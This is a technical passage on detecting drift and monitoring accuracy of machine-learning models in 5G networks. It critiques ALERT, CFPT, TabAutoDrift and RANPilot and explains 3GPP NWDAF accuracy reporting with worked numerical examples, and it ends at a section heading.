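An operator can score a traffic forecast once its date has passed, even if that takes 180 days. With some other models, the operator never learns the correct answers, as with a model that locates a phone from its radio measurements or one that classifies faults on a wireless link. Both are classifiers rather than autonomous agents, but an agent could act on their outputs, for example by restarting a link that seems faulty.

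### Why the error stays unknown

Engineers train a fingerprinting model for localisation on signal strengths recorded at many known positions. The model learns which pattern of strengths belongs to which position, then assigns a position to each new pattern. Scoring that answer requires the phone's true position, which the operator is using the model to find.

*5G Positioning Advancements with AI/ML* (Alawieh and Kontes, 2024) lists the obstacles to obtaining phones' true positions in 5G networks. Users' exact positions are private, and reference devices at known positions cost money. Phones can estimate their positions with other sensors, but the network often has little information about the quality of those estimates. Conventional radio positioning is a poor substitute because it works badly where there is no direct line of sight to the base stations, which is where a learned model is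 most useful.

Link faults are rare, and an engineer has to examine a link to confirm one. If engineers examine only the links that the model flags, they never find the faults it misses. Some radio models, such as those that predict the best radio beam, are easier to check because the network can measure extra beams and compare the results with the prediction, as *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) describes. But *Rethinking AI/ML for Air Interface in Wireless Networks* (2025) warns that checks against true values are slow and resource-intensive, and that a malicious phone could report false results that are hard for the network to detect.

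### ALERT: comparing raw readings and learned features

Tziouvaras and colleagues designed ALERT, a method that detects feature drift without labels. It compares a new batch of measurements with the original training data twice, once on the raw measurements and once on features that a small neural network has learned.

The network has three layers of 20 neurons and trains briefly on the original data and their labels. ALERT then passes the old and new data through it and keeps the outputs of the upper layers. These outputs are meant to contain less noise than the raw signal and more of the information that distinguishes one position from another.

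ALERT applies two statistical tests to each pair of datasets. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the same gap between distributions as KSWIN but converts it to a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that large a gap if both samples came from the same distribution. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the data into bins. If bin i holds a share $p_i$ of the old data and $q_i$ of the new, the standard definition is

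$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no significant difference. ALERT combines the results into a utility score for retraining. Let $k_D$ and $k_R$ be the p-values for the raw data and the learned features, and $s_D$ and $s_R$ the corresponding PSI values. Then

$$U=\frac{1}{2}\left[1-\frac{k_D+k_R}{2}+\sigma\left(\frac{s_D+s_R}{2}\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

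Tziouvaras and colleagues interpret a high score as drift, but they don't state the alarm level they used. The level matters because the scale is compressed, so healthy and drifted batches can have similar scores. U can't fall below 0.25, because σ equals 0.5 at zero. A healthy batch with two p-values of 0.1 and a PSI near zero scores 0.70, while a drifted batch with p-values near zero and a PSI of 0.1 scores 0.76. An operator would have to set the alarm level by scoring many healthy batches.

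The localisation data come from 25 Bluetooth receivers on light poles and walls in a campus park. Researchers placed a transmitter at each point of a grid for about a minute, in winter and again in spring. The link data consist of 8,492 series of signal-strength readings from a laboratory network, with artificial faults added. For each dataset, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) was trained on one batch and tested on the others. The classifier did worse on the drifted batches, so this drift was harmful.

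ALERT faced ten standard tests that compare raw data only. The table shows the three baselines for which the researchers give detailed counts.

| Method | Localisation: drifts detected | Localisation: false alarms | Links: drifts detected | Links: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Anderson–Darling | 5 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
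| PSI on raw data | 2 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

ALERT's results are good, but the baselines behave oddly. On the localisation data, PSI missed 8 of 10 drifts and raised false alarms on 18 of 20 healthy batches, so it would have been much more accurate with its answers reversed. Statistical tests set to a 5% false alarm rate raised nine or ten false alarms in 20 healthy batches, when they should have raised about one. Either the baselines had unsuitable settings or the "healthy" batches differed from the training data, so the size of ALERT's advantage is uncertain.

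The researchers also chose the neural network's size by looking for a high score on two clearly drifted datasets. This should help detection, but it does not ensure that the score stays low on healthy data.

### CFPT and TabAutoDrift: a score for retraining

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025), a second study by many of the same researchers, takes a different approach. It tests for drift by training auxiliary models and comparing how well they learn. Both of its detectors use the F1 score, averaged over all classes. For each class, the score combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

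The first detector, Confidence-Filtered Pseudo-Label Transfer (CFPT), runs the deployed model on the new batch and keeps the samples for which the model gives one class a probability of at least 0.9. It treats those answers as provisional labels. It then trains a separate classifier for five rounds on the original data and notes the F1 score after each round. A copy of this classifier trains for five more rounds on the new samples with their provisional labels. The utility score is the average difference between the two series:

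$$U=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|F_i^{\text{old}}-F_i^{\text{new}}\right|.$$

If the scores on the old data are 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and those on the new data are 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.37 and 0.40, then U is 0.52. CFPT recommends retraining because this exceeds its alarm level of 0.5.

The second detector, TabAutoDrift, compares two neural networks instead of using the deployed model's answers. It trains the first, a TabNet, on the original labelled data for five passes and records the F1 scores. A second TabNet learns the structure of the new batch without labels, by filling in values that the software has hidden, and then trains on the original labelled data. If the new data resemble the old, the two networks should learn the original task at a similar rate. TabAutoDrift uses the same formula and alarm level as the first detector.

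The alarm level is 0.5, the midpoint of the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers fixed it before the tests and used it on both datasets, which spares an operator some tuning. But it does not correspond to any chosen false alarm rate, and despite its name the utility score includes neither the resources retraining requires nor the accuracy gained. The score also drops if CFPT's copy trains for many more rounds on the new data, because the copy then learns that data well.

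The datasets are the same as ALERT's, but the drift is different. The localisation model was trained on 10 of 25 positions, and 10% to 55% of the readings in each drifted batch came from the other 15. The link model was trained on three of five classes, and 15% to 30% of each drifted batch came from the other two. A classifier can't predict a class that was absent from its training data, so if 55% of a batch comes from new positions, at least 55% of the predictions will be wrong.

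The researchers compared their detectors with five established ones. Two of these, DDM and STEPD, normally monitor a model's errors, so the researchers gave them 1 minus the model's highest class probability instead.

| Method | Localisation: drifts detected | Localisation: false alarms | Links: drifts detected | Links: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
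| CFPT | 8 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| DDM | 7 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| CUSUM | 7 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| ADWIN | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| STEPD | 6 of 10 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Page-Hinkley | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

The localisation results favour the new detectors. On the radio links, TabAutoDrift only matched CUSUM and Page-Hinkley. All the baselines used published settings, such as an alarm level of 50 for Page-Hinkley, and might have done better with settings suited to signal-strength data.

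The tests are also small. If the 20 healthy batches were independent, zero false alarms would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 14% on the false alarm rate. For three healthy link batches, the limit is 63%.

CFPT has a more basic problem with corrupted data. Tziouvaras and colleagues reason that if the new batch contains noisy samples and the copy can't learn from them, the deployed model should be retrained. But a failed receiver could produce such samples, and retraining would then teach the model the fault. CFPT can also miss a new position if the deployed model confidently assigns all readings from there to a neighbouring position, because the copy can easily learn such a consistent mistake.

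Even when an alarm is correct, someone still has to survey the new positions or identify the new faults before a classifier can be retrained to recognise them.

### What no test on inputs can detect

Pure concept drift leaves P(X) unchanged, so tests on inputs alone can't detect it. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that many methods advertised for concept drift monitor only the inputs and assume that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together.

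Suppose 1,000 phones are divided equally between a north hall and a south hall. The model's only input is whether the signal from one transmitter is strong or weak. The transmitter is in the north hall, so the model answers "north" for a strong signal and "south" for a weak one. A technician then moves the transmitter to the south hall.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signal, phone in north hall | 450 | 50 |
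| Strong signal, phone in south hall | 50 | 450 |
| Weak signal, phone in north hall | 50 | 450 |
| Weak signal, phone in south hall | 450 | 50 |
| All strong signals | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but half the signals are still strong. A test on these inputs is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the move, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Collecting more data doesn't help. Neither do ALERT's learned features or CFPT's provisional labels, because the software calculates both from the same inputs. A maintenance log that recorded the move would be far more useful.

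Real localisation models have many inputs, which makes pure concept drift less likely. If a second transmitter stayed in the north hall, phones there would usually receive two strong signals before the move and only one after it. Each signal would still be strong half the time, so testing the inputs together could detect a change that testing each one separately would miss.

The opposite case is an input shift that does no harm. Suppose the transmitter stays in place but 800 of the 1,000 phones gather in the north hall at lunchtime. The number of strong signals rises from 500 to 740, which gives a PSI of 0.25 and would trigger an alarm at any ordinary threshold. The model is still right for 90% of the phones in each hall, so its overall accuracy remains 90%. Tziouvaras and colleagues call this type of change prior-probability shift, because the mix of classes changes while the readings typical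 of each class do not.

The same 740 strong signals would appear if the technician had moved the transmitter and the crowd had gathered in the south hall, but accuracy would then be 10%. The inputs alone don't show which situation has occurred. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved more generally that unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine P(Y|X) as well. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

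### Confidence, disagreement and a few true values

Operators willing to make such assumptions can still get useful indirect evidence, for example from the model's confidence. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count how many samples fall in the region where a classifier is uncertain. Across ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, this method raised far fewer false alarms than tests on the inputs and performed about as well as a detector that had all the labels. This is probably because it ignores input changes that don't affect the model's decisions.

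Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of a labelled test set. Their method finds the confidence level that 10% of those samples fall below, say 0.62. If 18% of new samples fall below 0.62, the estimated error is 18%. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that a given level of confidence is equally informative on new data. It fails completely in the two-hall example, because the model is just as confident after the transmitter moves.

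Disagreement between models can also indicate drift. In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2022) train a "student" model to imitate the deployed "teacher" and track how often the two disagree. Disagreement tends to increase on unfamiliar inputs because the student has learned to copy the teacher only on familiar ones. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the student also copies the teacher's mistakes, so after the transmitter moves, both models would place the phone in the same wrong hall.

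The operator can detect such a failure only by using true values, but a modest number may be enough. If a technician checks 100 randomly chosen positions and the model is normally 90% accurate, the operator could set an alarm at 16 or more errors. This would detect a fall to 80% accuracy about 87% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. The calculation assumes that the sample represents all users and that the technician's positions are correct. A fixed reference device is easier to read repeatedly, but it tests only one place.

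To save labels, an operator can request them only when a label-free detector flags possible drift, as *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes. This is a good way to reject harmless input shifts. But if the detector monitors only inputs, pure concept drift never triggers a request, so the operator also needs some routine random checks.

Even when true values are available to measure a model's error, the cause of that error still has to be diagnosed. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that a change in a model's error and a change in P(Y|X) do not reliably occur together. For example, if a model is less accurate in one hall of a building, a crowd moving into that hall raises the average error even though the radio environment is the same.

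### From recorded data to a live network

Healthy data in the recorded datasets is probably more uniform than it would be in a live network. Each grid position in the park was measured for about a minute per season. If healthy test batches contain readings from the same minute as the training data, they lack much of the normal variation that a live detector has to ignore, such as rain, crowds and different phone models. The reported false alarm rates would then be too low.

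Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, located people in two underground mines from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field, measured with smartphones. Splitting one recording at random into training and test data overstated performance by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with a test on a new device, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. These figures don't transfer directly to radio signals, but overlapping or neighbouring samples can inflate the results of any such split.

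Platte and colleagues also retested unchanged models at one mine after 34 months, with a new phone and a person whose data was not used in training. In 95% of 299 repeated trainings, precision was at least 0.39, more than 16 times chance. The models therefore remained somewhat useful despite several simultaneous shifts. The true positions were uncertain because the original markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct them. Some apparent errors came from the new boundaries between positions, so a monitor that relied on these labels could have reported a surveying problem as model drift.

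Live sites also change in ways that the two wireless studies did not test. *Graph-based Fingerprint Update Using Unlabelled WiFi Signals* (2025) covers four sites over one to eight months and deals with both changing signal strengths and access points that appear or disappear. A new access point adds an input that the original model doesn't have. ALERT, CFPT and TabAutoDrift all compare tables with the same columns, so engineers would have to decide how to handle the new column before testing for drift.

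The experiments also used batches that were either healthy or drifted throughout, but on a live network a change can begin halfway through a batch, which halves the share of new data in it. The detectors already had trouble with small shares in the tests. TabAutoDrift was the only one to flag a batch in which 10% of the readings came from new positions, but it missed one with 15%.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that operators can rarely verify a drift alarm, and that researchers rely heavily on artificial drift for this reason. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the detector was right, because frequent retraining on recent data often helps even when an alarm is false. To measure a detector's false alarm rate on a live network, an operator could run it in shadow mode for several seasons and collect true values at random times as well as after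 alarms.

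## Accuracy checks in the 5G standards

Even when true values become available, the software that needs them may not receive them. In a 5G core network, one vendor's equipment may measure the traffic, another's may forecast it, and a third's may act on the forecast. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, has therefore defined messages for reporting how well a deployed model performs. It added accuracy monitoring for the core network in Release 18 of its standards.

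### The analytics function and its two parts

The network data analytics function (NWDAF) collects data from the rest of the core and from the operator's management system. It supplies statistics and predictions to other network functions, which 3GPP calls consumers. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. The analytics logical function (AnLF) runs trained models and delivers the results, and the model training logical function (MTLF) trains the models. An operator can put both in one NWDAF or install them separately.

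One consumer is the policy control function, which decides what quality of service each data session gets. Up to Release 18, it chose settings, used the NWDAF's analytics to check whether the service met its requirements, and adjusted the settings, often several times. In Release 19, it can start from settings that the NWDAF predicts will work. This reduces trial and error, but a bad prediction now affects a session from the start. The NWDAF and a consumer that acts on its predictions form an agent.

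### From a prediction to an accuracy report

A consumer subscribes to a type of prediction and can request accuracy information with it. 3GPP's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024), an early version of the Release 19 specification, describes the steps that follow. The AnLF makes its predictions and waits for the time to which each one refers. It then collects the value measured at that time and compares it with the prediction. In Release 18, 3GPP defined the reported accuracy as the share of predictions that were correct, together with the number of predictions:

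$$A=\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions}}.$$

The consumer can set an accuracy threshold, a reporting interval and a minimum number of predictions for each accuracy calculation. This minimum strongly affects how soon the consumer receives a report of a problem.

Suppose an AnLF forecasts a server's load one hour ahead, every five minutes, and 90% of its forecasts are normally correct. The consumer's accuracy threshold is 80%. At noon, a fault cuts the share of correct forecasts to 50%. The AnLF can't score the noon forecast until 13:00. If it calculates accuracy over the latest 20 scored forecasts, the figure should fall below the threshold at about 13:25. Using the latest 100 delays this until about 15:05 but causes fewer false alarms. If errors are independent, a model that is still 90% accurate scores below 80% in about 4% of sets of 20 forecasts and about 0.1% of sets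 of 100.

The definition also does not specify what counts as "correct". A load forecast is almost never exactly right, and 3GPP lets each vendor decide how close it must be. If 80 of 100 forecasts are within five percentage points of the measured load and another 15 are within ten, one vendor could report an accuracy of 80% and another 95% for the same forecasts. Neither figure reflects the size of the remaining errors, so a miss of 11 points counts the same as a miss of 60.

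In 3GPP's *Model Evaluation Metrics Enhancement* (2025), a proposal for Release 20, ZTE, Huawei, Nokia and other companies argue that the current metric does not suit models that predict continuous quantities, and that nobody can properly assess most of the NWDAF's analytics without a new one. They propose letting the NWDAF instead report a loss, calculated from the differences between predicted and actual values, along with the method used. For example, if it forecast loads of 60% and 70% and the actual loads were 64% and 58%, the mean absolute error would be 8 percentage points.

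For a model with several outputs, the NWDAF would report a single average, which can hide a failure in one output. If four outputs each have an error of 4 points and one output's error rises to 12, the average rises only to 6. A consumer that depends on that output would need a separate threshold for it.

### What follows a poor result

When accuracy falls below the threshold, the AnLF may notify the consumer to stop using the predictions for a certain period. The consumer may then pause its subscription without cancelling it. The AnLF sends a notice to resume either when accuracy improves or when the period ends, so the notice can arrive while accuracy is still below the threshold. The notice includes accuracy information, which the consumer can check before using the predictions again.

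A consumer can also ask to receive predictions only when they reach a preferred level of accuracy. Without such a request, the NWDAF delivers predictions on schedule, each with a confidence level.

The MTLF is responsible for retraining. The AnLF can store its inputs, its predictions and the measured values in a shared repository. The MTLF calculates the model's accuracy from this stored data or from new data it collects. It may then retrain the model or supply a different one.

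Before retraining a model, the MTLF may ask the management system for fault predictions about the equipment that supplies its data, and it may discard data that seem unreliable. This is the procedure's main protection against retraining on corrupted data. 3GPP lets vendors decide how to recognise bad data, so some products could have thorough protection and others none.

The table separates the requirements from the options. Few requirements apply unless the operator or the consumer has chosen to use accuracy monitoring.

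| Task | Required | Optional | Left to the vendor or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a prediction | Time of creation, period of validity, confidence | A preferred level of accuracy | How to calculate the confidence |
| Measuring accuracy | A value, if the consumer requested one and the NWDAF supports the check | Support for the check; threshold, interval and minimum number of predictions | When a prediction counts as correct |
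| Responding to low accuracy | No fixed response | Notice to stop, pause, updated prediction | What the consumer does in the meantime |
| Retraining | No fixed trigger | New data collection, retraining, replacement | How low accuracy must fall first |
| Checking the data | No fixed test | Fault predictions for data sources, discarding data | How to recognise bad data |

An independent auditor would also find the Release 19 procedure inconvenient, because a consumer can't request accuracy information without requesting the predictions as well.

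### When acting on a forecast makes it wrong

A consumer that acts on a prediction from the NWDAF may change the predicted value. If the NWDAF forecasts a load of 95% on a server, the consumer may move sessions elsewhere, so that the load reaches only 70%. The AnLF would then count the forecast as wrong, even though it was useful and might have been right if the consumer had not moved the sessions.

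To deal with this, a consumer can send feedback that it has acted on a prediction. The message gives the type of prediction and the time of the action, and can indicate whether the action will affect the measured values. The AnLF may take this into account, but 3GPP does not specify how.

The simplest method is to leave the affected forecasts out. Suppose the consumer acted on 10 of 100 forecasts and the AnLF scored all ten as wrong, while 81 of the other 90 were correct. The accuracy is 81% with the ten included and 90% without them. With a threshold of 85%, the consumer would receive a notice to stop only if the ten were included.

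Leaving out the ten forecasts has a drawback because they predicted overload, which the consumer most needs to know about. The remaining 90 mostly concern quiet periods, and could be 90% correct even if every overload forecast was a false alarm. An operator could learn more by occasionally not acting on a forecast of mild overload and recording what happened, at the risk of briefly slower service.

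### An early experiment on a 5G core

Manias and colleagues tested automatic monitoring and retraining in 2022, before these procedures were standard. They built their laboratory core from open-source software, added an NWDAF, and simulated the phones and base stations. The phones downloaded images from a server in three patterns:

| Pattern | Image sizes in pixels | Frequency of requests |
|---|---|---|
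| First | 16×16 and 32×32 | Highest |
| Second | 48×48 and 128×128 | Intermediate |
| Third | 256×256 and 512×512 | Lowest |

The model learned from one phone with the first pattern. The researchers then added the second and third patterns one at a time while the earlier ones continued. Collecting all the data took 16 minutes.

The monitor raised an alarm when the average of ten squared errors exceeded μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of individual squared errors in normal operation. This threshold is more lenient than it looks, because an average of ten varies less than a single error. If successive errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of σ/√10, or about 0.32σ, so the threshold would be more than six of those standard deviations above the normal mean.

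For example, with μ = 100 and σ = 150, the threshold is 400. The typical error would have to double, from 10 to 20 bytes, before the average batch reached it, so the rule misses moderate drift. However, one badly predicted packet can trigger an alarm. If the other nine squared errors are at their normal level of 100, a single error of 56 bytes is enough. Manias and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, which would show how often this happened.

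Without retraining, all but six batches from the second pattern raised alarms. The researchers tried two methods of collecting data for retraining. The first kept only the batches that raised alarms, and the second also kept the five batches after each alarm. The second method reduced alarms slightly more, by 84% instead of 81% for the second pattern and by 35% instead of 32% for the third. These percentages do not establish that it is better, because the figures for the second pattern would fit a drop from 32 alarms to six with the first method and to five with the second.

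About two thirds of the alarms for the third pattern remained under either method, so 25 extra rounds of training per alarm did not fully adapt the model to very different behaviour. The researchers do not report the model's errors on the first pattern after retraining, although phones with that pattern were still active and a model that adapts to new traffic can get worse on old traffic.

The experiment used squared error, which cannot be calculated from the standard's accuracy measure, the share of correct predictions. To run the same monitor through the NWDAF's standard messages, an operator would need something like the loss values proposed for Release 20.

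### Checking beam predictions on the radio link

On the radio link, the network can often check a model's prediction against the true value within milliseconds. A 5G base station can concentrate its signal into narrow beams that point in different directions. To find the best beam for a phone, it conventionally sends a test signal on every beam in turn, and the phone measures each one and reports the results. A model can shorten this sweep by predicting the strongest beam from measurements of only a few. 3GPP examined this use in TR 38.843, a technical report that sets out options and does not bind vendors.

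The base station checks the model's beam prediction by having the phone measure extra beams. Suppose there are 32 beams and the phone normally measures eight of them every 20 milliseconds. The model predicts that beam 19 will be strongest, at −80 dBm. When the phone measures all 32 beams, it finds −86 dBm on beam 19 and −79 dBm on beam 23. The model overestimated beam 19 by 6 decibels, and its choice is 7 decibels weaker than the best beam, so the phone receives a fifth of the power it would get from beam 23.

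Checking only the predicted beam takes much less measurement. It would reveal the 6-decibel error, but not the better beam. If beam 19 had measured exactly −80 dBm and beam 23 −73 dBm, this check would have shown no error, even though the phone would have been losing just as much power. The table shows how much measurement each option requires, assuming that the predicted beam is not one of the eight.

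| Method | Beam measurements in ten rounds | Saving compared with full sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep every round | 320 | None |
| Model without checks | 80 | 75% |
| Model, with the predicted beam measured once | 81 | 74.7% |
| Model, with one full sweep | 104 | 67.5% |
| Model, with five full sweeps | 200 | 37.5% |

Running a full sweep once every ten rounds allows a check every 200 milliseconds. This adds 30% to the measurements the model needs but preserves most of the saving.

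If too many checks fail, the base station can switch to another model, perhaps one trained for a different type of site, or fall back to full sweeps. The rule for doing so must account for how quickly checks accumulate. Suppose a healthy model picks a beam within 1 decibel of the best in 90% of checks, and the base station falls back whenever fewer than 16 of 20 checks succeed. A healthy model would fail about 4% of these tests, as in the load example, but because 20 checks take only four seconds here, each phone would trigger a needless fallback about every minute and a half. Requiring only 12 successes would reduce this to about once every 19 hours, and a model whose success rate had dropped to 50% would still fail 75% of tests.

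These figures assume that the checks are independent. On a busy street, a passing bus can block the same beam for several checks in a row, so needless fallbacks would be more common there.

Fallback uses four times as many measurements, but each full sweep provides both the eight beam measurements the model needs as inputs and the correct answer to compare with its prediction. The base station can therefore keep running the model in shadow mode and switch it back on once its predictions are good again. An energy-saving agent can't check its predictions this way while a cell is asleep.

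Phone positioning is harder to check because true positions are scarce. According to Taksande and colleagues, Release 19 allows either the core's location function or the NWDAF to monitor a positioning model, and the location function may respond by retraining the model or changing the positioning method. This monitoring still requires true positions.

### What accuracy reports reveal about the cause

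Many problems can cause the same fall in accuracy, for example from 90% to 70%, and some cause no lasting fall. The AnLF gets its true values from the same network functions that supply the model's inputs, so one faulty counter can affect both.

If a counter begins to report half the actual load, the model receives halved inputs and will probably forecast about half the actual load, which matches the counter's later readings. With forecasts one hour ahead, measured accuracy would fall when the fault begins, because forecasts made before the fault now look too high. It could recover about an hour later. An engineer who saw only the accuracy reports might blame a brief surge or dip in traffic, while the consumer went on managing a server twice as busy as it appeared. An independent measurement of the load would expose the fault.

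The standards allow the AnLF to compare several models that make the same type of prediction, which can narrow down the cause when accuracy stays low. If only one model gets worse, engineers should suspect that model or a recent update to it. If they all get worse, as in the US base-station data, the network or their shared data probably changed.

The MTLF can also describe the data it used to train a model, including the range, mean, standard deviation and distribution of each input. Comparing these with current inputs tests for feature drift. If the inputs look the same but accuracy has fallen, the cause could still be concept drift, a damaged model or incorrect ground-truth values. The description can also list the data sources and collection times. An operator that discovers a broken counter could use this list to find every model trained on its readings and take them out of service.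 All of this information is optional in the 3GPP proposal, so an operator that wants it should ask for it when buying the equipment.

To recognise an ordinary change, engineers need records from outside the NWDAF. 3GPP has a separate specification for managing models, which the European standards body ETSI publishes as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). An online copy of one chapter, itecspec's *5 AI/ML management functionality and service framework*, lists alarms and configuration information among the data that can be used to train models, alongside KPIs and the NWDAF's own analytics. If accuracy falls around the time of a configuration change, the timing is only circumstantial evidence that the change is responsible, because settings in large networks change often.

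The management side of the standards was still being developed in October 2024, when a draft study by 3GPP (2024) listed handling underperforming models in live networks as a use case. Divided responsibility can also be an obstacle. 3GPP has described running one vendor's model inside another vendor's function as a concern. If such a model gets worse, the company that trained it may hold the training data while the company that runs it holds the recent inputs and errors. Neither can then test for feature drift unless they share at least a summary of the data.

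## Ordinary changes mistaken for faults: a reconfigured radio network

A planned upgrade can make the models that run on a network wrong even when the network stays healthy. In *RANPILOT*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on a laboratory 5G network with three kinds of model. The first forecasts a phone's throughput over the next two seconds so that a video player can choose its picture quality. The second, an anomaly detector, learns the normal range of telemetry and raises an alarm when new telemetry falls outside it. The third, a reinforcement-learning agent, allocates radio capacity and moves phones between cells.

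### A second cell on a test network

The testbed used two software-defined radios as radio units, ordinary phones, and open-source software for the base station and the core. It recorded more than 60 measurements, some every 40 milliseconds. The researchers then made changes that operators make routinely. They added a cell, changed the rule for handing phones over between cells, adjusted the radios' gain and gave the agent a new objective.

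To find out how much traffic had left the training distribution, they recorded 20 minutes before a reconfiguration and 20 minutes after it, and cut both recordings into 2-second intervals. For the measurements x in each interval, they computed the highest cosine similarity to any training sample $x_j$:

$$s(x)=\max_j \frac{x\cdot x_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the measurements in some training sample were in the same proportions. After the change, most traffic still resembled the training data, but 8% of it (about 48 of the 600 intervals) scored below 0.7. In those intervals, throughput forecasts were wrong by more than 10 megabits per second, and videos stalled. Most of the failures coincided with updates to the radio control rules, such as those allowing handovers to the new cell.

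A share this small is hard to detect with a test on the whole distribution. If 92% of the traffic keeps its old distribution, the true Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap can't exceed 0.08 for any single measurement. KSWIN with α = 0.0001 would need more than 1,400 intervals (48 minutes of data) in each window before its threshold fell to 0.08.

The anomaly detector failed more visibly. When the two radios ran as separate cells with overlapping coverage, their signals interfered with each other, and the old detector frequently classified this as illegal radio interference. Only 46% of its alarms were real. Yu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The detector classified 50.1% of all samples correctly and found 86.5% of the real anomalies. Together, these three figures fit a test set in which about 44 of every 100 samples were anomalies. For every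 100 samples, the detector would then have raised about 82 alarms, 38 of them correct and 44 on the 56 healthy samples, which gives a false alarm rate of about 78%. This is only an estimate because the adapted detector's results imply the same mix of samples, but those of a partial version of the method do not.

During these false alarms, the new cell was working as planned and the telemetry was accurate. Some interference is normal where two cells overlap, but the detector classified it as an intruder because its training data came from a different layout. Readings that used to indicate an intruder were now harmless, so P(Y|X) had changed along with P(X). An engineer who trusted the detector would have searched for a nonexistent intruder or switched off a working cell.

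A reconfiguration can also hide faults. In another layout, both radios shared one distributed unit, and their traffic sometimes collided on the link to it. The old detector found none of these collisions, and its 30.3% accuracy came entirely from healthy samples. An operator would find this failure harder to notice than a flood of false alarms, because missed collisions trigger no alarms.

### Adapting the models before the change

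The proposed remedy, RANPilot, retrains the models before the operator changes the network. It emulates the planned layout, starting from ten minutes of real telemetry. The emulator replays this recording for equipment that will stay the same. For new or altered equipment, it adjusts the recording to account for distance, interference and the new control rules. A neural network then extends the resulting ten minutes of synthetic telemetry to an hour for the models to train on. Once the change is live, the models train further on real telemetry, prioritizing the stretches that differ most from normal traffic.

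The researchers measured "AI downtime", the time from the change until a model reaches 95% of its best performance. The network keeps running during this time.

| Model and change | Retraining after the change | RANPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput forecasts, new cell | 29 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Capacity-sharing agent, new cell | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Capacity-sharing agent, new objective | 21 minutes | 3 minutes |
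| Anomaly detector, two separate cells | 23.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Anomaly detector, two radios on one distributed unit | 19.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

For the throughput forecasts, 25 of the 29 minutes were spent collecting data from the new layout, which is why preparing the data in advance helps so much. In the two-cell layout, the adapted detector classified 97.5% of samples correctly from the start, and 95% of its alarms were real. The best possible model reached 99.8%, so the detector had no downtime by the stated definition. The published downtime of 2.4 minutes must reflect a stricter criterion.

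The comparison leaves out a simpler option that needs no emulator. An operator that knows when a cell will go live could ignore the detector for half an hour and let the agent follow a fixed rule until both the detector and the agent have new training data. The network would have no anomaly detection during that time.

RANPilot works only for changes that the operator plans and describes in advance, so it does not cover a crowd or a new building nearby. Yu and colleagues designed it for single base stations with one to four cells, and the synthetic telemetry was much less realistic when they moved the whole system to a site with no earlier recordings. The final stage also prioritizes the most unusual telemetry, so if the upgrade itself introduced a fault, the detector could learn to treat that fault as normal.

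### Why most alarms are false

Nearly half the samples in the two-cell test were anomalies. Real faults are rare on a live network, so a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false there. The adapted version still raised alarms on just under 4% of healthy samples. At that rate, if one sample in 1,000 were a real anomaly, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to drift monitors. An operator that checks one model for each of 10,000 cells every hour makes 240,000 checks a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 240 false alarms. If two models really drift each day and the monitor detects 90% of such cases, the share of alarms that are real is

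$$\frac{2\times 0.9}{2\times 0.9+240{,}000\times 0.001}=\frac{1.8}{241.8}\approx 0.7\%.$$

A monitor that detected every drift would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.00075%. Besides raising the alarm threshold, operators can try several ways of recognising ordinary changes and setting them aside.

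### Comparing an hour with earlier weeks

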